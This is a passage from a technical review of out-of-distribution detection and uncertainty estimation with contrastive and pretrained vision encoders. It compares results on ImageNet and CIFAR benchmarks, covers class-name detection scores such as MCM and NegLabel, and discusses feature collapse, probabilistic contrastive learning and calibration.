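In 2021, Stanislav Fort and others argued that good near-OOD detection requires fine-tuning a large encoder on the in-distribution classes. Barkley and colleagues' result on CIFAR-100 comes close to those of fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning is no longer necessary on that benchmark. A larger comparison on ImageNet suggests that fine-tuning can still help.

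*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) combined eight classifiers with 21 scores. The table shows FPR95 for four of the classifiers, using the score with the best test result for each entry, which makes every figure somewhat optimistic. The DINO encoders stayed frozen, with a linear classifier on top, while EVA-02 was fine-tuned first on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled collection, and then on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

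| OOD images | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels only | DINOv2, frozen | DINOv3, frozen | EVA-02, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 31.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 33.7% | 25.4% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 29.3% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 48.5% | 51.4% | 33.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 69.2% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 18.0% |
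| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 40.7% | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 68.7% | 64.4% | 65.0% |

*OpenOOD v1.5* counts the first three sets as far and the next two as near. The boundary is again partly a convention, since *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near.

The fine-tuned EVA-02 did about as well as the frozen encoders on far data. On Domain Bench, however, fine-tuning DINOv2 on a single kind of image made it much worse at detecting other kinds. ImageNet's classes cover many kinds of image, so whether fine-tuning harms far detection seems to depend on how varied the in-distribution classes are. EVA-02 and the DINO encoders also differ in other ways, though.

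Fine-tuning also seems to help CLIP detect new classes. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the original CLIP had an FPR95 of 87.0% with the best of seven scores based on class names. A version fine-tuned on ImageNet had 77.1%, and one first fine-tuned on about 12,000 ImageNet classes had 73.9%. The first gain is hard to interpret because the fine-tuned versions also used larger images and a wider choice of scores. The second is easier to attribute to the extra labels. They barely changed accuracy on the known classes, so they must have improved detection in some other way, perhaps by teaching the network about other classes similar to the known ones.

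### Captions and detection by class names

Captions largely determine what image-text training retains. They tend to name the main object, often in the same words used as class labels. The training task is therefore far from independent of the classes, so the main premise of label blindness does not hold. Captions seldom mention details such as a scratch on a metal part or the exact pattern of a surface, so the loss does little to make the network retain them.

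Tests on manufactured objects fit this account. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) gave a detector one normal example of each product and tested how well it found defects. DINOv3's features worked best, and CLIP's did much worse. But SigLIP also learns from captions and did better than CLIP, so training on captions cannot fully explain CLIP's poor result. The colour probes described earlier also show that caption-trained features retain much visible detail.

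Captions also allow a detector to work from class names, without any training images. The detector encodes each name as text and compares it with the image. Maximum concept matching, or MCM, turns the similarities into probabilities and flags an image if the highest one is low. Suppose the known classes are weasel and otter, and the image shows a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel. If the similarities are 0.28 for "weasel" and 0.25 for "otter", then at the usual temperature of 0.01 the probability of "weasel" is

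$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28} + e^{25}} \approx 0.95$$

and the detector accepts the tayra as a weasel.

NegLabel adds names of things outside the known classes. Its score is the share of the total similarity that falls on known names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} \exp(h \cdot t_c/\tau)}{\sum_{c} \exp(h \cdot t_c/\tau) + \sum_{m} \exp(h \cdot \hat{t}_m/\tau)}$$

Here $h$ is the image's vector, $t_c$ are the vectors of the known names, $\hat{t}_m$ are those of the added names, and a low score marks an unusual image. If the added names include "tayra", with a similarity of 0.30 to the image, the score drops to 0.12 and the detector flags the image. If the only added name is "glacier", with a similarity of 0.10, the score stays at almost exactly 1.

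The added names can make a large difference. *OODD* (2025) reports that, with ImageNet as in-distribution data, NegLabel lowered FPR95 from MCM's 30.9% to 1.9% on iNaturalist plants, but only from 57.8% to 43.6% on textures. Rozumnyi and colleagues varied the list of names while keeping the encoder and formula fixed. The table shows FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

| Added names | CLIP (base size) | SigLIP 2 | Average of eight encoders |
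|---|---|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores | 87.0% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words far from the known names | 80.2% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Look-alikes of each class, from a language model | 73.4% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| True names of the test objects | 33.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

The last row shows that SigLIP 2's features contain most of the information needed to recognise these new classes, although it is not a usable detector because it requires knowing the classes in advance. The other detectors lack the right name to compare with, much as the text detectors in Balachandran's study lacked examples of the unfamiliar class.

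The best word list depends on the OOD data. On iNaturalist plants, the dictionary words gave an average FPR95 of 1.2% and the look-alikes 40.4%, but the look-alikes did better on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Combining the two lists gave 5.2% on plants and 58.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Part of the trade-off between near and far data therefore now comes from the choice of words rather than from the features.

Names are less useful for specialised images. Three CLIP-based detectors did poorly on a simple task with almonds in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of industrial photographs. CLIP also classified the known categories badly, so the encoder itself was unsuited to the task. The paper concludes that such models inevitably fail on specialised data outside their training distribution. That is a strong claim to base on one task, although CLIPN's results on facial expressions give it some support.

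DINOv2 often detects out-of-distribution images better than CLIP, even when only CLIP is given the class names. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 28.3% for DINOv2 with nearest neighbours and 42.7% for CLIP with MCM over four OOD sets for ImageNet. On one fine-grained test, it reports 17.2% for DINOv2 and 29.9% for a CLIP-based method. It attributes the difference to image detail that CLIP fails to capture. But the detectors use different scores as well as different encoders, and DINOv2's detector had access to training images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of captions.

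### Did pretraining already include the unusual images?

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images probably contains most of the classes in these benchmarks, and perhaps some of the test images themselves. The results may then overstate how well a detector would handle something new to the encoder.

Rozumnyi and colleagues' results provide some evidence of this, although they did not design the experiment to test it. ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD consist of images from ImageNet-21k, on which EVA-02 was fine-tuned. On those two sets, EVA-02's FPR95 was 13 and 20 points lower than that of frozen DINOv3. The difference was only about one point on NINCO and textures, and close to zero on Fi-ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXt V2, also fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, shows a similar pattern, outperforming DINOv3 by 13 points on ImageNet-OOD and one point on NINCO. The overlap with ImageNet-21k therefore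 probably explains much of the advantage, whether the benefit came from the images or from their labels.

One reply is that "out-of-distribution" is defined relative to the task, not the encoder's training data. For a system that sorts weasels from otters, a tayra is out-of-distribution even if the encoder was trained on images of tayras. Having learned what a tayra looks like makes the encoder more useful, so there is no need to exclude tayras from its training data.

 

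The reply does not cover classes that no collection could contain, such as a new disease. Tests on unfamiliar material are more informative about these classes, but there are few such tests. One is the Domain Bench test with chest X-rays and colon tissue, which is evidence only that encoders can detect new kinds of image, not new classes within one kind. Familiarity with a class does not ensure that an encoder will detect it as out-of-distribution either. Tayras and tubas are common on the web, yet every encoder accepted most of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k as in-distribution.

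### Do benchmarks reward sensitivity to style?

Most OOD sets come from a different source than the in-distribution images, so detectors may be able to separate the two by the superficial cues described earlier. To reduce this problem, Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from 2,597 images in ImageNet's validation set that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each image with the help of reverse image search and a description from a language model, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. The known and unknown images therefore went through the same collection process.

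The best FPR95 for EVA-02 was 65.0% on this set and 16.9% on NINCO. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since 655 images give a margin of less than four points either way. But the two sets differ in more than style: over half of the 655 images show close relatives of a known class, and all of them had misled the people who first labelled ImageNet.

The results for MCM, averaged over eight image-text encoders, help to separate these explanations. FPR95 was 60.9% on NINCO, 83.1% on the close relatives in Fi-ImageNet-1k and 75.6% on its other images. Most of the gap from NINCO remains when the close relatives are excluded. This remaining gap could come from the shared style or from how the images were selected (one example is a cloudy sky that someone had labelled as wool). The data do not show how much each contributes.

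Other evidence suggests that style does not explain all of the success on near out-of-distribution data. Barkley and colleagues reduced all the images in their small-image tests to the same resolution before enlarging them, and the large DINOv3 encoder still reached 0.970 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain similar photographs.

Some benchmarks also make detectors look worse than they are, because their supposed OOD images contain known classes. EVA-02's average FPR95 was 12.2% on hand-checked samples of 11 popular sets, compared with 22.6% on the full sets.

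Whether a detector should react to style depends on its purpose. In the "full-spectrum" test in *OpenOOD v1.5*, known classes also appear in unfamiliar styles, and the detector should accept these images. An encoder may retain the information needed to do this. In *DINOv3* (2025), a system built on the frozen encoder located familiar objects in images with six kinds of shift much better than earlier systems did. But that system learned from labels which differences to ignore. A distance score on the same features marks a drawing of a dog as unusual if the training images were all photographs, even when the user only wants to detect new animals.

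## Do contrastive features give better uncertainty estimates?

Users of a classifier often need to know both whether an input is unusual and how likely the prediction is to be right. A drawing of a dog, for example, can have a high distance score whether or not the classifier recognises the dog. Contrastive features can help detect unusual inputs, but the evidence that they help estimate how likely a prediction is to be right is mixed.

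### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a classifier trained on handwritten digits receives a blurred digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and then a photograph of a shoe. The blurred digit causes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input. More training data would not remove it, because such digits are 4s about half the time. The shoe causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of similar training data and would shrink if training included shoes.

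The usual measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, mixes the two. Suppose we train two networks on the same digits and average their predictions:

| Input | First network | Second network | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred digit | 50% "4", 50% "9" | 50% "4", 50% "9" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Shoe | 100% "4" | 100% "9" | 1 bit | 0 bits |

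The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both inputs, so that number cannot tell a user whether to ask for a sharper scan or reject the input. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use a standard decomposition to separate the two kinds:

$$\underbrace{H(\text{average prediction})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(\text{class}; \text{network})}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\text{average entropy}}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

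The epistemic part measures how much the networks disagree. It is 0 bits for the digit and 1 bit for the shoe.

Disagreement can't be measured with a single network. Either network in the table, used alone, would appear completely certain about the shoe. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an ensemble has similar total entropy for two inputs but much higher epistemic uncertainty for one, at least one of its members has lower entropy for that input than for the other.

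Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty causes practical problems when a system selects images for people to label. Mukhoti and colleagues had networks select from 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A network that selected the images with the highest entropy never exceeded about 50% accuracy, presumably because it kept selecting ambiguous digits. One that selected images with unfamiliar features reached 70% with 240 labels.

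### Uncertainty from distances in feature space

Ensembles take a lot of compute, so several methods estimate epistemic uncertainty with one network. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits one Gaussian per class to the features and treats low density as high epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, the entropy of the class probabilities indicates whether the input is ambiguous. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still presents the method and notes that it is easy to implement.

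DDU takes the class probabilities from the ordinary classifier rather than from the Gaussians. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that a model with one Gaussian per class may be unable to give both the best density estimate and the best class probabilities.

The method can detect the shoe only if the shoe's features lie away from the digits' features. In feature collapse, an encoder maps unlike inputs to the same place. Domain feature collapse, described earlier, is one form. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates feature collapse with a classifier for two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane into a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

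They studied Gaussian processes, predictors whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, applied to learned features. The training objective includes a penalty of the form

$$\log\det(K + \sigma^2 I)$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between training images and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. For two images with similarity $k$ and a noise level of 0.1, the determinant is $1.1^2 - k^2$. The penalty falls from 0.19 to −1.56 as $k$ rises from 0 to 1, so once the predictions fit the labels, training rewards the encoder for moving images together.

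The usual remedy limits how much the encoder $f$ can shrink or stretch distances:

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le d(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. Networks approximately enforce both limits with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which restricts how far each layer can stretch a vector.

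Van Amersfoort and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the unusual images. They report AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876 for two Gaussian process methods without the constraint, and 0.959 and 0.958 with it. The unconstrained encoders also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

A constraint on distances between images also has a basic weakness, because pixel distance is a poor guide to how different two photographs are. Moving an object slightly can change many pixels. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that the constraint improved detection on simple datasets but not significantly on CIFAR-100. It also made networks trained on ordinary digits worse at classifying coloured ones. They suggest that forcing the encoder to retain colour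 introduced misleading associations. Pretraining the encoder with labels on ImageNet improved both accuracy and detection.

### Does contrastive training prevent feature collapse?

Contrastive training works against collapse because an encoder that has to match views of the same photograph must distinguish photographs even when they share a label. In a toy example from Winkens and colleagues, adding contrastive training to supervised training recovered a coordinate that was not needed to predict the labels.

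Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared Winkens and colleagues' method with other ways of estimating uncertainty. They used CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths, and tested whether wrong predictions had higher uncertainty than right ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one.

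| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary classifier | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| DDU (density, distance constraint) | 0.673 | 0.635 |
| Density, with training to reconstruct the image | 0.790 | 0.726 |
| Density, with contrastive training | 0.794 | 0.750 |
| Gaussian process output (SNGP) | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 |

Contrastive training gave much better results than DDU, but about the same as the entropy of an ordinary classifier, which requires nothing extra. The comparison with DDU doesn't isolate the effect on collapse, because the contrastive network also trained for longer, used stronger augmentation, and was more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images (94.5% against 88.4%). Training to reconstruct the image gave similar results, so the benefit may come from any task that makes the encoder retain more information.

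The density methods in this comparison were competitive at out-of-distribution detection. Postels and colleagues attribute the methods' weaker results here to information in the features that is unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. The earlier example with a class axis and a brightness axis illustrates this. An image at (1, 18) is six standard deviations from its class mean, but only in brightness, so a classifier that uses the class axis classifies it easily. An image at (0, 0) is five standard deviations from either mean, and the classifier can only guess. Yet a density score ranks the first image as more uncertain. Non-label information that helps detect unusual images can therefore make the same score worse at predicting errors.

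Contrastive features learned without labels spread out evenly, which conflicts with density scores. To avoid this conflict, *A Simple Framework for Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* (2020) trains a separate uncertainty model on the frozen features.

Another way to use contrastive features is to compare an input with labelled examples. *Multi-Similarity Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes earlier work that estimates epistemic uncertainty from the density around an input and aleatoric uncertainty from how much its neighbours' labels disagree. The blurred digit should have both 4s and 9s as neighbours, while the shoe should have few close neighbours.

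### Probabilistic contrastive learning

An ordinary encoder represents each image as a single feature vector, whether it shows a clear digit or a blurred one. Probabilistic contrastive learning represents each image as a distribution over feature vectors, which should be wider for more ambiguous images.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, use von Mises–Fisher distributions, which resemble a bell curve on a sphere:

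$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\kappa(x)\, \mu(x)\cdot z\big)$$

The encoder predicts the centre $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$ of a distribution for each image $x$. A higher concentration means a narrower distribution and less uncertainty. The loss, MCInfoNCE, draws many random vectors from each image's distribution, computes the InfoNCE fraction for each draw, and averages the fractions before taking the logarithm.

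A simplified case shows why this rewards accurate uncertainty estimates. Suppose the blurred digit's match is a 4 half the time and a 9 the other half, and the network has to choose between one 4 and one 9. If the digit's distribution is narrow and lies among the 4s, the network might give the 4 a probability of 0.99, for an average loss of (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. If the distribution is wide enough to give each candidate a probability of 0.5, the loss is only 0.69. For a clear 4, whose match is always a 4, the narrow distribution is better, with a loss of 0.01.

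Kirchhof and colleagues proved that the encoder with the lowest loss recovers the true concentration of every image, and the true centres up to a rotation of the whole sphere. The theorem assumes the following:

- Each image comes from a hidden point on a sphere, and all points are equally likely.
- The hidden point of a match is scattered around that of the original image with a known concentration, while non-matches are random.
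- What an image leaves uncertain about its hidden point follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution.
- The encoder's own distributions average out to an even spread over the sphere, and the number of non-matches is unlimited.

At the lowest loss, the encoder reproduces the true relative chance that any two images match. That chance depends only on the angle between the two centres and on the two concentrations. The proof shows that the chances for all pairs together determine these angles and concentrations.

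The third assumption is doubtful for the blurred digit, because a von Mises–Fisher distribution has only one peak and the 4s and 9s may lie in separate places. Kirchhof and colleagues leave distributions with several peaks to future work.

They tested the method first in a simulation with known concentrations, then on CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last two columns compare predicted uncertainty with disagreement among the labellers and with how much of the image was cropped out. The other two losses also predict distributions.

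| Loss | True concentration (simulation) | Human disagreement | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCInfoNCE | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Expected likelihood kernel | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Hedged instance embeddings | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Hedged instance embeddings failed completely in the simulation but did as well as MCInfoNCE on photographs. The expected likelihood kernel did best in the simulation and worst on photographs. Success on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a loss recovers the true concentrations. The result for cropping is also somewhat inflated, because Kirchhof and colleagues used the same correlation on validation images to choose which stage of training to keep.

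In the experiment on photographs, matches were images of the same class and the encoder had been pretrained on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't test instance discrimination. The network also used the length of the feature vector as the concentration. Unfamiliar images tend to have short vectors too, so a short vector could mean either a blurred digit or a shoe. The theorem covers only images that can occur in the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for the shoe.

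### Stochastic VICReg embeddings

*Enhancing out-of-distribution detection through stochastic embeddings in self-supervised learning* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea, adapting VICReg and Barlow Twins so that the network predicts a mean and a variance for each feature. An extra loss term pulls these distributions towards a standard normal distribution.

The best score uses KL divergence between distributions, instead of straight-line distance, to find the nearest training images. If two features have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the straight-line distance between them is 0, but the divergence from the first to the second is 0.32. The score can therefore detect an input that is unusual only in the width of its distribution.

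The study trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows AUROC for VICReg.

| OOD images | Highest class probability (uses labels) | Nearest neighbour, straight-line | Nearest neighbour, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.837 | 0.936 | 0.954 |
| House numbers | 0.790 | 0.907 | 0.972 |
| Places365 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.821 |
| Textures | 0.769 | 0.805 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.799 | 0.706 | 0.742 |
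| Tiny ImageNet | 0.800 | 0.731 | 0.783 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.810 | 0.858 |

The average hides a familiar split. The label-free score was better on the first four datasets, but worse on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which resemble CIFAR-10 most closely. (The paper calls these two "far" and the others "near", the reverse of the usual terms.)

The supervised baseline is also weak. It is a classifier trained with labels on features learned without them. Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 on house numbers for a larger network trained with labels throughout, using the entropy of the class probabilities. This is far above the baseline's 0.790. Even in this study, the baseline reached 0.806 on ordinary VICReg features.

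About half of the improvement over ordinary VICReg came from the features and half from the score. Straight-line nearest-neighbour distance gave 0.769 on ordinary features and 0.810 on stochastic ones, and replacing that distance with KL divergence raised the stochastic result to 0.858. But in a second variant, which moved the randomness from the encoder to the projection head, KL divergence did slightly worse than straight-line distance (0.785 against 0.796). With Barlow Twins, the best stochastic result was 0.813, hardly better than the 0.812 of a label-based score on ordinary features. The study covers only one in-distribution dataset, so it is unclear how far the VICReg gain would carry over to others.

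### Calibration is separate from detection

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If half of the predictions have 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 65% accuracy, the ECE is (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075.

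Calibration and detection can change independently. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all class scores by one number chosen on held-out data. This can greatly reduce calibration error but does not change the features, so a density detector built on them performs exactly as before. Conversely, Mukhoti and colleagues report an ECE of 0.0085 on CIFAR-10 for both an ordinary classifier and DDU, while the AUROC on house numbers was 0.944 for the ordinary classifier and 0.979 for DDU.

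Early work on label-free training often treated better out-of-distribution detection as evidence of better uncertainty estimates in general. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to predict rotations as well as classes. Average detection AUROC over eight kinds of unusual input rose from 0.914 to 0.962, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. They did not report calibration error. Detection gains were uneven, with FPR95 falling from 45.4% to 8.9% on textures but only from 45.9% to 44.9% on CIFAR-100.

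Khosla and colleagues measured calibration on corrupted ImageNet photographs. They report that calibration error grew with the strength of the corruption under cross-entropy training but not under supervised contrastive learning. Supervised contrastive learning uses labels throughout, so the result does not apply to features learned without labels.

The stochastic embeddings of Janiak and colleagues had mixed effects on calibration. They took the variant of VICReg that had best detected unusual images on CIFAR-10 and pretrained it on ImageNet. Compared with ordinary VICReg, this variant lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a classifier trained on the frozen features from 0.112 to 0.038 for scenes and from 0.445 to 0.315 for flowers. But when they fine-tuned the network on 1% of the ImageNet labels, the variant raised ECE from 0.044 to 0.220.

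### Calibration of large pretrained models

Older networks were usually overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but its low confidence gave it a much higher expected calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). BEiT was among the best detectors in de la Jara and colleagues' comparison, which again shows that a model can be good at detection and still be poorly calibrated.

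Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. However, a correction fitted to ordinary images can fail on unusual ones. The newer networks are underconfident, and image corruption partly cancels this by lowering their accuracy more than their confidence. If temperature scaling has already raised their confidence, the same drop in accuracy can leave them overconfident. On the most strongly corrupted images, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.034. The study does not separate contrastive pretraining from other kinds, so it cannot show whether contrastive features helped.

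Contrastive training teaches the encoders which caption fits best, but the confidence of the resulting classifier depends heavily on the temperature. In the earlier example with the tayra, "weasel" had a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 0.01, but the same similarities give 0.51 at a temperature of 1. Temperature probably explains why two papers seem to disagree about CLIP's calibration. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls CLIP naturally well calibrated before fine-tuning, while *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) finds that the raw similarities of CLIP and SigLIP give nearly uniform probabilities.

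Fine-tuning can disturb calibration even when the temperature suits the original model. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP by learning the text input that accompanies each class name. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that prompt tuning left CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. The classifier receives the new classes' names and can choose them, so they are not out-of-distribution in the usual sense. But overconfidence about them is a reason for caution with detectors that rely on class probabilities.

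*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the original model to correct the fine-tuned one, adjusting the confidence for each image according to how far fine-tuning changed that image's class scores. The method needs no further training, and it improved calibration on both familiar and new classes across 11 datasets and five ways of fine-tuning. Like domain filtering, it relies on keeping the original encoder available after fine-tuning.
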